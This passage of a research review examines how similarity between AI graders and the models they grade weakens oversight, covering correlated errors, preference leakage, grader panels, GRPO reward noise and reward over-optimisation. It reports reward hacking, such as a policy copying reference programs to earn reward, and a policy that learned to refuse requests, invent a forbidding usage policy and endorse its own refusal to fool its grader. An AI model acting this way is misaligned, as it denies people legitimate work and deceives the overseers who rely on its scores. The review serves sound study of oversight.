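Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept this fraction but changed what counts as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency treats them as agreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is

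$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ the options of question $x$. This is how often the models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement comes from two imaginary independent models that give the right option the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than between those two.

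The team first tested whether graders favour models similar to themselves. Nine graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the solutions. The team measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the grader on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%).

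Pass rates and similarity had an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this arises because models similar to a good grader also tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine graders. Goel and colleagues call this an affinity bias, though it may have little to do with what the grader prefers. A grader that works out its own answer will pass more wrong answers from a model that shares its mistakes, as the formula predicts.

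The effect was weaker in most of the larger graders. The correlation fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.42 for the 72B version, and from 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.45 for the 70B version. It was 0.65 for both Gemma graders. This is only mild evidence against the same-lineage claim, because pass rates combine right and wrong answers and so do not measure the false-acceptance rate.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student model learns from labels produced by a weaker supervisor, and often ends up better than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 with the accuracy gap between the two models held constant). Before this training, the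 students had an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 points below the supervisors. They gained 7.4 points.

A student might improve because the supervisor's labels bring out knowledge it already had, or because the supervisor knows things it does not. To separate these explanations, the team also trained a version of each student on correct labels. When that version was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, which only its own knowledge can explain. When that version was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was still right 42.2% of the time, which points to knowledge it gained from the supervisor. A supervisor with the same gaps as the student could not add such knowledge.

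### Similarity rises with capability

The most direct evidence on the same-lineage claim comes from Goel and colleagues, who sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They computed each model's average similarity to the others in its group on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to avoid it.

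The team compared only models from different developers so that distillation and continued training would not affect the result. The trend therefore applies to models in general. It suggests that a grader from another company also becomes less independent as models improve, which would make a grader's lineage matter less.

Graders do not necessarily miss a larger share of errors as their similarity to the graded models rises. These benchmarks are hard, and most models on the leaderboard were far from perfect. If the error rate falls from 60% to 30% while the correlation doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the missed share falls from 68% to 58% under the formula. The same rise in correlation would raise the missed share much more for models that rarely err.

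### Agreement on the same wrong answer

CAPA combines how often two models fail on the same question with how often they then give the same wrong answer, and each affects grading separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured only the second, using answers from two leaderboards. They also fitted a regression to see which features of a pair of models predicted their agreement.

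| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if choices were random | Same developer | Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | +6.6 points | +5.0 points |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% | +2.2 | +13.5 |

The last column adds up the three accuracy terms of the regression. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where each model's base architecture is public, sharing an architecture added a further 7.6 points. So models that share a developer or architecture agree more on wrong answers, but on HELM, which includes many of the well-known commercial models, accuracy had about six times as much effect as a shared developer.

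In a third test, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings. Two models' deviations from the human ratings were again more correlated when both models were accurate, while the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some pairs of models agreed so often that an undisclosed connection seems likely. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Two Llama models with a known common origin agreed on 97%. Because lineage is hard to establish from the outside, a laboratory that picks a grader from another company cannot be sure the two models are unrelated.

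These results support the idea that shared errors grow with capability, but they do not show that lineage matters more as models improve. The HELM regression has no term that would allow the gap between related and unrelated pairs to widen with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also used each developer's most accurate model as a grader that marks an answer correct when it matches the grader's own. Such a grader overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. Suppose the grader errs on 10% of questions and a graded model errs on 20%. Both err on 8% of questions, including 7% on which they give the same wrong answer. The grader passes those 7% plus the 78% on which both are right, so the graded model appears to be 85% accurate instead of 80%. If a stronger model errs on 5% of questions, errs together with the same grader on 4%, and matches its wrong answer on 3.5%, it appears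 to be 92.5% accurate instead of 95%. In the experiment, some graders inflated the scores of their own developer's models particularly strongly.

### Wrong keys and hard questions

Two models can also appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. On 160 questions, all 37 models were wrong. Bradley examined seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, and in six of them the listed answer was wrong or more than one option was right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports errors in the MMLU-Pro key, along with benchmark questions that have no single best answer. Both correlation studies drew much of their evidence from MMLU-Pro.

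Bradley regards such near-unanimous cases as exceptional, and they are too few to explain the high agreement across thousands of questions. They could still distort the trend, because wrong answer keys account for a growing share of apparent errors as models make fewer real ones. Suppose two models' real errors are independent, but 1% of the questions have a wrong key, so both models are marked wrong on them. The measured correlation between their errors is 0.02 if each model really errs 30% of the time, but 0.33 if each really errs 2% of the time. A correlation that rises with capability on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence until somebody has checked the questions that most models get wrong.

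Difficulty has a similar effect without any fault in the key. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues, a study that Garg had co-written, and applied the approach of Goel and colleagues to it as well. Both earlier studies in effect treated all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues instead modelled the chance that model $j$ is right on item $i$ as

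$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how hard the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then looked at the correlation that this left unexplained. It was far smaller than in the earlier analyses, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

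The correction can also hide real dependence, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not appear to be correlated. The correlation emerged as they added models from other developers, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can make any pattern of shared errors look like independence. For HELM, they could not tell whether the shared errors came from the difficulty of the questions or from real dependence. On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that followed family and contributor more than accuracy or subject, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real dependence.

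Wrong answer keys and hard questions have different consequences for a laboratory choosing a grader. A grader that accepts a correct answer has not missed an error, even if the key marks that answer wrong. But if a question is hard for every model, the grader misses the policy's error on it whether or not the two models are related. The total share of missed errors depends on the raw correlation, while the corrected correlation helps predict whether an unrelated grader would miss fewer.

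### Tempting options

Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. Some wrong options attract both people and models. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that even small models, when they answered wrongly, picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. This is unsurprising, since language models learn from human text.

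Tempting wrong options could also explain part of why more capable models share more errors. Weak models guess, and when two of them guess wrong on a question with nine wrong options, they pick the same one 11% of the time. Better models rule out the implausible options, and if only two plausible wrong ones remain, two models that both answer wrong will match half the time. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, fits this explanation. Gemma 3 270M spread its errors evenly across the kinds of wrong option, while Gemma 3 27B chose near-matches 16 percentage points more often than unrelated options.

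CAPA assumes that wrong choices spread evenly over the options, so it counts such agreement as excess similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to a given question coincide, and counts only agreement above that rate. Applying such a measure to successive generations of related and unrelated models would test the same-lineage claim better than either of the 2025 studies.

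### Newer comparisons outside multiple choice

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, so no list of answer options could steer them toward the same errors. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods that give extreme values less weight. They tended to guess too high or too low on the same questions.

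*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on people. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Part of every forecasting error comes from the unpredictability of the event, which affects all forecasters alike. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give each event a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. The figures for people come from other research, where unpredictability may account for a different share of the error.

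Capable models from different developers do not always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12. The weaker models, all near the top of the deviation scale, had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. With 62 tasks, the margin of error for the two best models' correlation is about 0.25, which still rules out a high correlation between them.

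### Tastes that pass through training data

Lineage can also affect a grader's preferences when no answer is plainly wrong. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on text from a model related to the grader. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three source models then graded the resulting policies by comparing their answers to two sets of open-ended requests.

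The leakage score compares how often a student wins under its own source model and under the other grader. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate of student $i$ when model $j$ is the grader, and $\bar W_i$ for the mean of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own source is the grader and 40% under the other grader, the score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same for the Qwen students. Only the pairs with Gemini had high scores, so the result may reflect a difference between Gemini's judgments and those of the other two graders as much as a general tendency of graders to favor related models.

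The team then took the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini and varied how closely the grader was related to the model that generated that data.

| Relation between grader and source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the grader's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source trained on the grader's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
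| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

Preferences were therefore almost unchanged by an extra step of distillation but weakened quickly between versions of a model. A score of 8.9% corresponds to win rates of about 54% and 46%, and a score of 2.8% to about 51% and 49%. The training method also mattered, as the score fell to 5.2% when the source model only stated which of two answers was better and the student learned from those choices.

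The graders did not seem to recognise their students. When they guessed which answers came from their own students, their accuracy was near chance, although a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style and format accounted for part of the effect. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a grader, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their format cut it to 9.8%.

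The leakage score does not measure which grader was right, so it cannot be used to estimate how much discrimination suffered. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, which suggests that graders relied less on taste when there was something definite to check. The smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suspect that small models learn mainly the surface features of their training data. If so, this kind of leakage should shrink as policies improve.

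*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) tested graders trained for different characters. A grader's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but graders favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. That slight preference matches the low same-family scores in the table. Stories have no gold labels, so neither experiment measures how many errors a related grader would miss.

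### Grading across families

If models from the same family share more errors, a grader from another family should catch more of them. Three comparisons from 2026 measure the difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten open graders that chose between two answers, and two Qwen graders whose training differed only in random seed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

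| Source | Error correlation, related graders | Error correlation, others |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36–0.39 (same model, different seed) | 0.24 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 |

In all three studies, related graders shared more errors than unrelated graders, but unrelated graders also shared many. Kohli's figure for related graders is based on two pairs, and the three highest correlations in that study were between models from different families, the highest being 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The related graders in *SynthAVE* may include one model used with several prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of family.

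Kohli's models erred on about 32% of the items. If one of them checked another's verdicts and passed only the mistakes it would make itself, the formula implies that it would miss 62% of a related model's mistakes and 59% of an unrelated model's. The gap between 0.53 and 0.34 would matter more, especially at low error rates. If the models erred on 2% of items, those values would mean missing 54% of a related model's mistakes and 35% of an unrelated model's.

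None of these studies tracks the gap across model generations, so the same-lineage claim's prediction that it will grow remains untested. Recent graders may differ from one another more than the older figures suggest, since the errors of the three 2026 graders in the rubric study overlapped by about a fifth at most. However, overlap and correlation are different measures.

### Why a mixed panel adds less than its size suggests

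Panels of graders would be a simple remedy if their members' errors were independent. Nine independent graders that are each right about two thirds of the time would almost never all be wrong. When their errors are correlated, the formula for repeated votes of one grader applies, with $\rho$ as the average error correlation between members. A panel of any size is then equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent votes.

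| Panel | Graders | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, no number of graders can provide more than the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes, and five graders already provide 2.0. Changing the prompt's wording or the output's randomness made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best model of each family did not help either, since the seven remaining models provided the equivalent of 1.9 votes.

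Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they appear. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be on items where the human majority was itself a doubtful standard. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, where the labels do not depend on such a majority.

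Whether a panel of graders is worth using depends on which single grader would replace it. Kohli's panel reached 72.0% on the main dataset, about the same as its best member (71.8%) but clearly better than its average member (67.5%). On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%, because weaker graders with shared errors outvoted Sonnet. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy barely helped. The panel in *SynthAVE*, by contrast, beat all its members. A laboratory with enough gold labels to identify its best grader may do better with that grader alone. If it lacks those labels, a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad grader. In either case, adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

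## What weak discrimination does to reward models and training

When developers use a grader to rank models, its random errors mostly average out. In training, each score changes the policy a little, and the updated policy produces the next answers to be scored. Small systematic errors can therefore build up over hundreds of updates, even if the grader does well on a fixed test set.

### How scores become a training signal

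A trained reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, which produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, gives the loss for each pair as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

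Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs when they found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or uncertain. As a policy's answers become closer in quality, more of the comparisons that matter for training will be of the second kind.

A model that writes its score as text can also supply the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had such graders score answers from 0 to 9. As the reward, they used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gave each one, which separates answers that would otherwise tie.

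In both cases, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise its average reward, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Compressed scores in group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the grader scores them all. In the version that *FairJudge* (2026) uses, the advantage of answer $j$ is

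$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

If all eight answers score 9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If seven score 9 and one scores 8, the mean is 8.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The 9s get an advantage of +0.38 and the 8 gets −2.65, the largest magnitude possible in a group of eight. The advantages would be the same if the eighth answer had scored 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

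Such a strong push is appropriate when the odd answer contains a real error, as when it alone fails an automatic test and also gets −2.65. But when a grader's scores are bunched, the lost point may be chance. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the grader gives each a 9 with probability 0.9 and an 8 otherwise. Noise alone produces non-zero advantages in 57% of such groups. A one-point error does much less harm when the scores are spread out. If the eight scores run from 2 to 9 and the grader gives a 5 instead of a 6, that answer's advantage moves only from +0.22 to −0.16.

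Random noise in a grader's scores slows training, but it mostly cancels out over many prompts because it has no constant direction. A consistent preference keeps pushing training the same way. If a grader gives equally good answers a 9 but takes off a point for unformatted prose, the advantages computed from those scores depend only on layout.

The mathematics of GRPO supports this concern. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in each prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division by $s$ improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward was a noisy score from a reward model. It made little difference with noise-free right-or-wrong rewards, because in a group of eight such rewards $s$ always lies between 0.33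 and 0.5 unless all the answers tie. With a finer reward, $s$ can be near zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that a single vote out of 40 could then count as much as a unanimous one, but treats this as a worst case, since one of its models trained normally under these conditions.

Finer scores therefore do not solve the problem by themselves. Probability-weighted means rarely tie exactly, and scores between 8.98 and 9.02 produce full-sized advantages too. This helps if the hundredths of a point reflect quality. If they are mostly noise, the advantage can even have the wrong sign, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out. In a large group with independent, normally distributed errors, an answer one standard deviation better than the group's average gets a positive advantage with probability

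$$\Phi(\sigma_q/\sigma_e),$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality in the group and $\sigma_e$ the grader's error. The probability is 98% when quality varies twice as much as the error, and 69% when it varies half as much. A policy whose answers become more alike thus gets a worse training signal from the same grader.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Without the division by the spread, small gaps between scores instead make training slow, however accurately the reward model ranks answers, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. When it is close to zero, changing the policy hardly changes its average reward, so the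 gradient used for training is also close to zero.

The team proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about ten times as long. For a simplified policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be quick if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others.

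They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training pairs that the policy had written. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but had smaller gaps between its scores. All the rewards were on the same scale. Some of the results follow.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
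|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half of them from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but with small gaps between their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model beat training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, so they do not show that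 accuracy is generally harmful. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could then fall.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. So a reward model that clearly separates an old policy's answers may give nearly equal rewards to a new policy's answers, and the new policy may then learn little. Benchmark scores can fail to reflect such differences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench correlated with worse training results. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), produced similarly good policies.

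This result means that compressed scores can slow training even when they rank answers correctly. Grader B in the first section ranked six answers perfectly with scores between 9.0 and 9.4. It would be ideal for picking the best of several answers, where only the order matters, but a model trained on its scores would learn slowly. Stretching the scores, which GRPO's division does automatically, would restore the speed without changing the order. Stretching wouldn't help with Grader C, which gave every answer a 9. Real graders usually lie between the two, and stretching their scores amplifies noise along with real differences in quality.

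### Selection by the grader

Even with well-spread scores, training removes mainly the errors the grader catches. Suppose 60 of a policy's 100 answers are right, 30 contain errors the grader catches, and 10 contain errors it misses. Training then teaches the policy to write only answers that pass, with right answers and missed errors still in a ratio of 60 to 10.

| | Before training | After training |
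|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 85.7% |
| Wrong answers the grader catches | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong answers the grader misses | 10% | 14.3% |
| Pass rate | 70% | 100% |
| False-acceptance rate | 25% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy of the grader | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The training was worth doing because it cut errors from 40% to 14.3% of answers. But the pass rate makes the policy look perfect, and undetected errors have become more common. The grader's discrimination fell to chance although the grader did not change, so training alone can make the moving-answer claim true. A laboratory whose grader fails on a newly trained policy should not conclude that the grader has become worse in general. An unrelated grader that catches half of the remaining errors would still be useful.

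In this example, training longer against the same grader cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are right, because right answers and undetected errors earn the same reward. The same limit applies when the grader is used as a filter. A grader that shares the policy's errors lowers this limit. If the policy starts out 90% right and the grader passes every right answer, the final error rate is 1.1% when the grader misses 10% of the errors and 3.9% when it misses 37%.

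Real training can end up below this limit because questions differ. On a hard question, perhaps 2% of the answers are right and 20% are wrong in a way the grader misses. Selection then leaves a policy that is wrong 91% of the time on that question, and whatever habit produced the passing answers may spread to other questions. *Kevin* (2025) describes such a case in training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. When a small model could not write a correct program, it often copied or wrapped the reference program. These answers were probably the only ones to earn any reward, and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group reinforced them disproportionately.

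The pattern of a grader's errors can matter more than their number, because a policy can learn to produce any feature that reliably earns a false acceptance but can't exploit random ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which systematic false acceptances made training collapse in ways that the overall error rate did not predict.

### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

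If some wrong answers score higher than right ones, more training eventually lowers quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the classic study of the effect. They used a fixed reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against these. The fixed model's score, known as the gold score, first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

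$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the trained reward model and its data. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, so leaving out the separate reward model does not prevent the effect.

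Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold score among possible answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may only exploit the reward model's errors. Data raises the ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. The gain is also proportional to $\sigma$, so it shrinks when a policy's answers are close in quality.

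With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which explained at least 95% of its variation in nearly every setting. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as their gold grader and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these graders. When the graders scored without reasoning, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them, while the gold score rose at first and then dropped sharply. Larger graders generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the drop, but none prevented it. Neither a KL penalty nor question-specific rubrics from the gold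 grader solved the problem.

Increasing the size of a reward model can keep improving a policy even when the reward model is already larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on pairwise verdicts from Qwen3 graders. A gold grader then rated the policies. It was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. The best Elo rating for a 4-billion-parameter policy was 1488 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter grader, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter grader and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter grader. The 231-point difference between the first and last ratings corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about 79% of comparisons.

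These gains were for graders without reasoning. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter grader produced a slightly better policy than the larger one (1507 against 1451). Reasoning graders were more accurate than non-reasoning graders on a fixed test set at every size, yet they led to worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one series, a grader with 79.2% accuracy also led to a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

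By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against reasoning graders kept gaining under the gold grader. One such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add its own assessment that the refusal was correct. All of the more than 100 answers the team inspected followed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B still rewarded it after the team rewrote the grading prompt to warn against it. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its grader. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this result does not show that the pattern would fool graders from other companies.

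The two studies may disagree because each gold grader favoured graders like itself. Liu and colleagues' successful graders had learned from the gold grader's written reasoning, and this distillation could have passed on its blind spots. When they trained reasoning graders on its scores alone, the gold score dropped, as it had with graders that did not reason. Raychev and colleagues' gold grader gave verdicts without reasoning, and graders that also skipped reasoning did better. Raychev and colleagues mention shared preferences as a possible explanation but did not test it. A different model preferred the stories from the no-reasoning runs in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

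Some evidence also suggests that stronger policies stop improving sooner when trained against a fixed grader. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. But the largest policy still had the highest peak, and with the non-reasoning grader, larger policies did better.

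### Starting the reward model from the policy's own base

Developers often build the reward model from the same model as the policy. *Llama 2* justifies this by arguing that the reward model then has the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model that lacked some of that knowledge could not distinguish true details from invented ones and might reward confident fabrication. The report does not test this rationale by comparing against a reward model built from an unrelated base model.

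*RewardBench 2* provides some later evidence for this. It reports that training results dropped significantly when the reward model's base did not match the policy, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a policy from the Tulu series. Results also dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The study tested only a small set of reward models that used the same tokens as the policy, so these results provide little evidence about models less closely related to the policy.

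The argument against a shared base is that it brings shared errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of training text. From each copy they made five reward models per task, also with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

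The reward models' scores differed much more on answers that one of them had ranked as the best of many. Models that shared its pretraining also overrated those answers, while the others scored them significantly lower. The gap persisted at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. Combining five reward models worked better when their pretraining differed. On a summarisation task, the summary selected from 64 candidates beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90.0% with five that did not.

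Reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. Training policies for helpfulness against the combined reward models raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models favoured these features, so averaging did not remove the preference. The experiment compared reward models with one another, not with the policy, so it is only indirect evidence against using the same base model for the reward model and the policy.

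Reward models also inherit values from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the base models' probabilities and tended to grow with the models' size.

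To rule out differences in training data, the team trained reward models on both bases with identical preference pairs. The gap narrowed with training, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. In a further test with Alibaba's Qwen as a base, 100,000 pairs were not enough. A published pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method deliberately preserved features of the base. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the team did not train policies with these reward models. But a reward model with the same base as the policy is likely to reward leanings the policy already has, which makes it poorly suited to correcting them.

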